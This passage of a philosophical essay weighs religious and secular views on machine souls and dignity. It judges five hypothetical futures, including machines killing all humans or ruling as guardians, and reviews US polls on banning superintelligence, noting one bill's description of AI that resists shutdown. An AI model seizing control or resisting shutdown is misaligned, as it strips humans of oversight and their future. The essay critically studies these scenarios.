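Leo apologises in the same encyclical for the centuries in which the Church confidently drew the boundaries of moral concern in the wrong place, and *Will the Pope Owe an Apology to AI* argues that he risks repeating the mistake. Kravcenko, in *SSE Riga Associate Professor Dmitrijs Kravcenko on §99 of Magnifica Humanitas*, praises much of the encyclical but expects §99 to age badly. The National Catholic Register's *No, AI Isn’t Conscious. But Saying So Invites Further Discernment* defends Leo's answer but accepts that people can no longer avoid the question. Catholics can disagree with Leo here because they need not accept every statement in an encyclical as binding doctrine.

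Long reports that Brian Cutter, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, argues that if humans have immaterial souls, we should give at least a middling probability to future AI systems having them too. If we met intelligent aliens who behaved much as we do, Cutter argues, it would be unreasonable to dismiss the possibility that they had souls just because they were made of different stuff. He proposes that a body receives a soul when it is fit to work with one. A rock is unfit because it would give a soul nothing to do. A body with senses, a wide range of behaviour and some means of holding thoughts in view might be fit, and a machine could have all of these. Alan Turing gave a playful version of this argument in 1950. He wrote that people who built thinking machines would no more usurp God's power to create souls than parents do, since both would only be "providing mansions" for them.

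The commission's theology offers a way to resist the comparison between Cutter's aliens and a computer. The commission follows Aquinas in treating the soul as what organises matter into a living body, and it rejects any sharp division between mind and body. A follower of Aquinas would therefore object that the aliens are alive and a computer is not, and this is where the comparison is weakest. But the commission also teaches that a new person can come into existence only through a direct act of God, and it would be bold to say that God could never act in this way for a machine. Even Leo's broadest statement, that no computational system can "create a heart that gives itself" (paragraph 233), does not rule this out, because on Catholic teaching parents cannot create a soul either.

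If machines could feel pain but had no conscience, Catholics could place them near the animals, which the commission describes as sentient creatures that deserve care and respect but are not persons. If the machines could also love and tell good from evil, they might be persons, and owning one would be slavery. Building them might then be wrong in itself. One of Long's readers drew this conclusion from the Church's opposition to cloning and in vitro fertilisation, which is based partly on the belief that people should beget children and not manufacture them.

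If machines had dignity, the case against replacing humanity would still hold, because the human beings whom Leo's prohibition protects would lose none of theirs. The warning against idolatry would also hold, though one argument for it would fail. *Antiqua et Nova*, in a passage reprinted in Inside the Vatican's *Letter #20, 2025, Monday, February 3* (2025), quotes the Book of Wisdom's claim that a man is better than the objects he worships, because he has life and they never have. A Christian would still have to refuse to worship a living object, as she refuses to worship emperors.

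### Other religious traditions

Jews share the verse about God's image, and have also thought for centuries about artificial people. In the Talmud, a rabbi named Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. Zeira speaks to the man and, when he doesn't answer, tells him to return to his dust. Around 1700, Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi asked whether such a creature, a golem, could be one of the ten people needed for public prayer. He concluded that it could not. He reasoned that Zeira would not have destroyed Rava's man if that had been murder, and he read the verse in Genesis as protecting only those who grew inside another human being. His reasoning would exclude a machine however well it spoke. But since Zeira tested the man by talking to him, a reader could also conclude that a golem able to reply would have been a different case.

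A passage in the Mishnah, the oldest part of the Talmud, can be used against treating minds as interchangeable. A king stamps many coins from one die and they all look alike, but God stamps everyone with Adam's seal and no two people are the same. Some Jewish writers are also warmer towards technology than Leo is. In "The Lonely Man of Faith" (1965), Rabbi Joseph Soloveitchik argued that people who died helplessly in epidemics lacked the dignity of achievement, which humanity gained by building hospitals and discovering treatments. But he thought people also needed humility and surrender before God.

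In the Qur'an, God tells the angels that he will place a *khalifa*, a steward or deputy, on the Earth. The angels object that humans will shed blood there. The philosopher Seyyed Hossein Nasr holds that the office depends on obedience to God, and writes that nothing on Earth is more dangerous than a steward who has forgotten that he is God's servant. His criticism of secular humanism resembles de Lubac's. His view of stewardship also counts against guardianship, since a steward may delegate tasks but can hardly hand over the office itself to his own tools.

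Muslims also speak of *fitra*, the innate disposition with which God creates everyone, and in the Qur'an Satan vows to make people alter God's creation. Jurists have used that verse against cosmetic changes to the body. But according to a well-known report, when a companion of Muhammad lost his nose in battle and his silver replacement festered, the Prophet told him to get a gold one. So the tradition has long accepted artificial parts that restore what someone has lost, and the hard cases, as with Sandel, are those that add something new.

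Buddhists have less reason to defend a fixed human nature, because they deny that anyone has a fixed self. In an ancient dialogue, the monk Nagasena tells King Milinda that a person's name is like the word "chariot", which is only a name for wheels, axle and frame put together. Someone who accepts this will find it odd to upload her mind to live forever, since she has no unchanging self for the computer to preserve. James Hughes, a Buddhist and a transhumanist, thinks that enhancement could still help people become kinder and less attached to themselves. Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues proposed in "Biology, Buddhism, and AI" (2022) that we should measure intelligence by how widely a being cares about the suffering of others, and that AI could take the Buddhist vow to help all sentient creatures.

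Buddhists also value human birth. They hold that humans have enough trouble to start seeking liberation and enough freedom to continue. The gods of Buddhist tradition live so pleasantly that they seldom seek it, while creatures in hell suffer too much to try. A guardianship that made everyone as comfortable as those gods might therefore be a spiritual misfortune. The Dalai Lama, who does not believe in a soul, reached the same conclusion as Cutter about machines. In a discussion published in *Gentle Bridges* (1992), he said he could not rule out a stream of consciousness entering a computer, if the computer became a suitable basis for one.

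American evangelicals took a firmer position in *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* (2019). Its signatories expected AI to far surpass many human abilities, but denied that it could ever equal the worth of those who bear God's image. They could therefore hold this position even if machines outperformed people at every skill. The drawback is that no discovery about machines could change their minds, even if a machine pleaded intelligently with them not to hurt it.

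### Believers who welcome transformation

Some believers think God wants humanity to change a great deal. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin saw evolution as a movement from matter to life to thought. He expected human minds to draw together around the planet and finally meet in Christ, at what he called the Omega Point. The Vatican warned in 1962 that his works contained serious errors, but they have had many admirers. Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister, argues in *Re-Enchanting the Earth* (2020) that AI is part of the evolution Teilhard described. She hopes it will connect people more deeply, and has little interest in a transhumanism that only improves individuals.

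Teilhard's story resembles Sutton's four stages of the universe. But Sutton needs a reason to welcome whatever evolution produces next, and Teilhard has one, because he believes that God is guiding the process. God would also have guided it when it produced tapeworms and smallpox, however, so a believer still has to judge which developments to help and which to fight. Teilhard also held that people would become more themselves as they drew together, so a future without people would fail by his own standard.

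The Christian Transhumanist Association commits its members to working against illness, hunger, oppression, injustice and death. Members can point out that Jesus healed the sick and that Saint Paul called death the last enemy. The commission would answer that they confuse divinisation with its opposite, self-deification, since eternal life is God's gift and not something people can make. But Christians already believe that God heals people through surgeons, and the commission says that human freedom cooperates with grace, so both sides can accept the use of technology. They disagree about whether a longer life on Earth is part of what God promised.

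The commission's answer has even less force against the Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006, whose disagreement with the commission about enhancement is mostly a disagreement about God. Joseph Smith, who founded the Latter-day Saint movement, taught in 1844 that God was once as we are now and that people can become gods. Catholics consider self-deification absurd because an infinite gap separates the creator from his creatures. Smith's followers believe that God and humans belong to one family and differ in how far they have progressed, and the association's members think science may be one of the means God provides for progressing.

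### Shared verdicts

Religious and secular humanists often condemn the same things. Catholics and Kantians both oppose killing people to make room for better machines, Catholics because each victim bears God's image and Kantians because no person has an equivalent that could replace them. The Catholic Herald (2026) says that Leo's whole encyclical depends on the view that human beings are not interchangeable information processors whose value lies in their output. Harcourt shares this view. Both groups also object to people handing over their judgement to a machine, which the Vatican calls idolatry and Kant would have called tutelage.

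This agreement is useful in politics, as it was to the delegates who wrote the Universal Declaration. A rule that limits the power of AI companies protects people whether its supporters base it on Genesis or Kant. Having both reasons also helps if one fails. Christians who lost their faith would still have Kant's argument, and believers would still defend the injured infants his account leaves out even if philosophers refuted it.

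The reasons for objecting matter more when nobody is wronged, as in a voluntary handover. Secular humanists then have to rely on considerations such as the value of humanity or the projects that would lapse. A Catholic could say that life is a gift that humanity as a whole has no right to refuse, and the commission already complains that posthumanists take no interest in new births. The Church also honours priests and nuns who have no children, but it can, like Sidgwick, admire celibacy in some people and still be appalled at the idea of everyone practising it.

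## Five futures judged step by step

The three humanist grounds can give different answers about the same future, so a judge can easily pick whichever one supports the verdict she already had. She can guard against this by working through five steps in order:

1. Fix the facts. Say whether humans survive, who governs, how the change comes about and whether the successors feel anything. If a fact is uncertain, give it a probability.
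2. List who is affected. Keep those who already exist, or will exist whatever happens, apart from those who would exist only if the plan went ahead.
3. Ask whether the future is good for beings like us, whether it respects each person and whether it leaves people free. If no humans remain, also ask whether humanity ought to continue.
4. Decide whether each answer forbids the future or only counts against it. A prohibition holds however much good there is on the other side.
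5. Check the result against the best objection an informed opponent could make, and change it if the objection succeeds.

The facts come first because people who seem to disagree about values may only expect different things to happen. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to identify the premises behind what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI. On the danger of extinction, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects countermeasures to keep up with dangerous systems, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Values and definitions mattered more when guests discussed AI and human relationships.

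Successionists, by contrast, can accept a pessimist's forecast and welcome the outcome. The definitions of the five futures fix most of the facts, so the remaining disagreements are mostly about values.

### Forced replacement

In forced replacement, conscious machines with better lives than ours kill all humans. People lose everything on Nussbaum's list of capabilities and have no say in it. Human nature and emancipation both count heavily against this future, but a successionist can reply that the machines gain more than we lose. Dignity rules out that reply, because one being's gain cannot justify another's death.

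The best objection comes from the total view. The definition makes these machines conscious, but anyone deciding whether to build them would be uncertain about that. In the invented example used earlier, humans have 100 billion units of welfare and the modest machine minds have 1,000 billion. If the machines feel nothing, they have none. Let *p* be the probability that they feel. The expected welfare of the machine world, which is the average of the two possibilities weighted by their probabilities, is then

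*p* × 1,000 billion + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* × 1,000 billion

The machines' expected welfare is more than 100 billion whenever *p* is above 10%. Someone who was 80% sure that the machines felt nothing would still have to prefer them, because their expected welfare would be 200 billion. The median expert in Caviola and Saad's survey gave a 50% chance that someone will have created a digital mind by 2050. This suggests that a believer in the total view might quite easily reach 10%, although it is not the chance that any particular machine feels.

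The threshold assumes that machines with feelings would have good lives. Suppose instead that they have a 30% chance of being content and a 25% chance of suffering to the same degree. Their expected welfare is then only 50 billion, and the total view favours keeping humans.

Dignity can enter this calculation as a constraint or as a weight. If it is a constraint, the judge strikes out every option that involves killing people before she adds up any welfare, so forced replacement is wrong even when *p* is 100%. If it is a weight, she adds a cost *D* for killing 10 billion people, and replacement comes out ahead when

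*p* × 1,000 billion > 100 billion + *D*

The table gives the threshold that the probability of machine feeling must exceed for replacement to come out ahead. A penalty of 400 billion units, or 40 for each person killed, raises the threshold to 50%. A penalty of 900 billion raises it to 100%, so replacement can never come out ahead. But a successionist can overcome any such penalty by proposing more machines.

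| How the judge counts dignity | Machines would have 1,000 billion units | Machines would have 10,000 billion units |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 10% | 1% |
| As a cost of 400 billion | 50% | 5% |
| As a cost of 900 billion | Replacement never wins | 10% |
| As a constraint | Replacement never wins | Replacement never wins |

A judge who weighs dignity against other goods might therefore condemn forced replacement today but have to approve of it once somebody designs a bigger computer.

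The constraint is itself hard to apply, because real decisions usually involve a risk of killing people, not a certainty. It can't forbid every such risk, or nobody could drive. But if it forbade only killing that is certain, a company could build a machine with a 5% chance of wiping out 10 billion people and claim to have broken no rule, although the expected number of deaths would be 500 million. Driving is easier to justify because each driver imposes only a tiny risk, accepts a similar one from other drivers and benefits from the roads. A few people who impose a large risk on everyone else without asking come much closer to doing what the constraint forbids.

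### Guardianship

Under guardianship, humans live well while machines make every important decision. This arrangement also affects later generations, who never agreed to it. It is hardest to judge if people cannot dismiss the machines without causing disaster.

This future does fairly well by the standard of human nature. Machines could provide nearly everything on Nussbaum's list except a share in political choices, and someone might reasonably give that up for an end to cancer and war. Guardianship could also respect dignity. Nobody has to die for it, and the machines could tell people the truth, govern by principles people could share, and protect humans who cannot reason.

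Guardianship fails on emancipation. The philosopher Adam Bales, whose work Chin and colleagues summarise, distinguishes three ways AI might disempower people: it might actively exercise power over them, undermine their ability to get desirable things, or play the key role in determining humanity's future. People who were well looked after could still get most of what they wanted, but the machines would by definition determine their future. The machines would also be a kind master in Pettit's sense, however seldom they interfered. Chin and colleagues add that people need to be able to change their goals, not just set them once. If one generation asked the machines for safety above all, its grandchildren could not choose to take more risks.

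Guardianship is the wrong choice as long as a freer future is possible. A defender of guardianship will say, as one man told Teslo, that it is much better than everyone dying. If those were the only two possibilities, he would be right, and guardianship would be acceptable even by the standard of emancipation. But he needs evidence that no freer future is available, and people who hope to build the machines are not impartial judges of that. His argument also justifies only emergency powers, and guardians whom nobody could dismiss would decide for themselves when the emergency was over.

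### Voluntary handover

In a voluntary handover, everyone freely stops having children, nobody dies early, and conscious machines inherit the world. The handover affects only the last generations and the machines, because the children people might have had will never exist.

The last generations miss out on bringing up children, a large part of many human lives, but they could have had children and chose not to. This choice is compatible with dignity if everyone makes it freely and knows what it involves. It is also compatible with emancipation if people can change their minds while they are still young enough to have children. Kant's objection to binding later generations does not apply, because there are no later generations to bind.

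But universal agreement is a demanding condition. If 99.9% of 8 billion people agreed, the other 8 million could keep the species going, and nobody would be entitled to stop them. So if most people, but not all, want a handover, the result is a smaller humanity living beside the machines, unless somebody uses force.

If everyone did agree, the verdict would depend on whether humanity ought to continue. Cohen's reason for keeping what already exists is the most useful here, because it applies even if the machines share our capacities and carry on our projects. It also applies when nobody is wronged. The man who burned his Vermeer wronged nobody, but he still had a good reason to keep it. The same reply can be made to an opponent who might call Cohen's reason sentimental because the machines are happy and no humans are left to object.

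The most defensible verdict is that a voluntary handover wrongs no one, but that people have a real reason not to choose it, though a very great improvement might outweigh that reason. A Catholic who believes that humanity has no right to refuse the gift of life would judge the handover more strictly.

### Gradual enhancement

Gradual enhancement consists of many choices, and anyone judging it has to assess them both individually and together. The choices affect people who alter themselves, the children they design and anyone who stays unaltered.

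Human nature can be a reason against a particular change, such as removing grief, but it seldom rules one out, because a change that deprives people of something might also cure a disease. Dignity rules out forcing changes on people or breeding a class of servants, and emancipation rules out any change that takes away people's ability to object.

The process as a whole can still look alarming when every step is acceptable. Suppose each generation keeps 95% of the traits it inherits and replaces the rest. Parents would not find their children very strange, but after 50 generations, or about 1,300 years, only about 8% of the original traits would remain (0.95^50 ≈ 0.08). An opponent can object that nobody ever consented to a change of that size. But nobody in the eighth century agreed to contraception, aeroplanes or universal suffrage either, and we do not usually conclude that our ancestors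 were wronged or should have been able to veto us.

It is harder to say whether the people at the end of the process would continue humanity. They might under Sauchelli's condition, which requires continuity of both ancestry and culture. But if the remaining 8% did not include the ability to understand our books, only ancestry would connect them to us, and humanity would have ended, though no one could say when. Gradual enhancement is acceptable if people choose each change freely and can reject it later, and it continues humanity as long as the descendants still understand some of its culture.

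### Unconscious replacement

If the machines that replace humans feel nothing, only humans are affected, and nobody gains. Humans lose everything that is good for them, and no one is left to be free. If the change comes by force, it violates human dignity, as any other mass killing does. If people agreed to it because they thought the machines were conscious, someone may have deceived them, or they may all have made an honest mistake. An honest mistake wrongs nobody, but the outcome would still be a disaster by their own standards, because they meant to leave the world to conscious successors.

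The total view leads to the same verdict, since welfare falls from 100 billion units to zero. Under a few views, some forms of this future would be acceptable. Benatar could welcome it if nobody suffered or died early, and people with an equivalence view would not object to a painless change that everyone chose. But even the painless version would destroy something people had reason to keep.

The possibility of unconscious replacement is also a reason to delay a voluntary handover, because no one yet has a test for feeling in machines. Suppose that the chance that they feel is 50%. Replacing humans now gives an expected 500 billion units. If people first found out, and handed over only to machines that did feel, the expected total would be

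0.5 × 1,000 billion + 0.5 × 100 billion = 550 billion

So even someone who cares only about total welfare should wait to find out whether the machines feel, unless the answer will never come or waiting would reduce that total by more than 50 billion. The advantage of waiting shrinks as people become more confident that the machines feel, and disappears only when they are certain.

### The verdicts compared

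| Future | Human nature | Inherent dignity | Emancipation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardianship | Mostly satisfied, but people have no share in political choices | Satisfied if the machines are honest and protect everyone | Fails | Wrong to choose while a freer future is possible |
| Gradual enhancement | Possible losses at each step, by a standard that may change | Satisfied if nobody is forced or treated as inferior | Satisfied if people can refuse changes and later reject them | Acceptable on these conditions, and continues humanity if descent and culture both last |
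| Voluntary handover | The last people give up raising children, and no humans follow them | Satisfied if everyone agrees freely | Satisfied if people can change their minds | Wrongs no one, but there is a reason against it |
| Forced replacement | Humans lose everything | Forbidden | Fails | Wrong, whatever the total welfare |
| Unconscious replacement | Humans lose everything | Forbidden if it involves force or deceit | Nobody is left to be free | A disaster on almost every view |

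### Common errors

People who argue from human nature often treat what is typical as good. Most people in recorded history had little say in government, so it is wrong to object to guardianship on the grounds that humans have always governed themselves. If what is typical were good, guardianship would be fine. Replacing "natural" with "common" can reveal this mistake. For example, "Grief is common, so nobody should remove it" is unconvincing. A more convincing argument may be that people who cannot grieve would lose the ability to love anyone as irreplaceable.

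The usual error with dignity is to add it up as if it were welfare. Changing the number of machines can reveal this error. If a judge's verdict on killing people depends on whether there would be 1,000 billion machines or 10,000 billion, she is using dignity as a weight. She may defend that openly, but she should not call it inherent dignity.

Another error is to treat some people's consent as everyone's. We can check for this by asking who could have refused, and what would have happened if they had. For instance, the guests at Faggella's symposium could consent to their own replacement, but they could not consent for their neighbours.

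### Surveys on building superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, the signatories wanted the ban to last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable.

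At the same time, the institute published a survey, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The firm questioned 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The firm defined superhuman AI for them as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", and told them that people disagreed about whether to develop it. 30% said nobody should ever develop it, and 34% said developers should first confirm they could control it and make it safe. 16% supported development through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and the firm classed another 16% as ambiguous.

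Both sides can misuse these numbers. Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who, according to the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), wanted development as quickly as possible. His 95% would then include people who were content with normal commercial development and people with no clear opinion. On the other side, 52% of those who worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, so asking only them would give a misleading picture of what the public accepts.

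Later surveys also found opposition, but its size depends on the question. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026 about AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything. Of these voters, 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Common Dreams reported a Data for Progress survey of more than 1,300 likely voters, in which 68% supported a bill to prohibit superintelligence permanently and 25% opposed it. But the bill also included a temporary pause on other advanced AI and described superintelligent programs as able to resist being shut down, so some supporters may have cared mainly about those features.

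AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, shows that support for a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's depends heavily on the alternative. Support was 63% when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% when it was mandatory safety standards. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. When Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered adults four options in September, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

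None of these questions was about whether machines should replace humanity. People who want superintelligence because it might cure cancer have not agreed to be replaced. Neither have people who would accept it once it was under control, since humans could not control machines that had replaced them. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the American government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

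The surveys also covered only Americans, and opinion elsewhere may differ. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks grew between 2022 and 2025 in many of the 30 countries surveyed. That question was about AI in general, so the answers do not show that those people would accept superintelligence.

The amount of consent needed depends on the decision. A majority may decide how a country regulates a risky technology, as it decides on speed limits, as long as the law protects those who were outvoted. "Strong public buy-in" is a reasonable condition for building superintelligence that people can control and switch off, but it would be far too weak for a plan to replace humanity, because no majority can consent to replacement on behalf of those who refuse.
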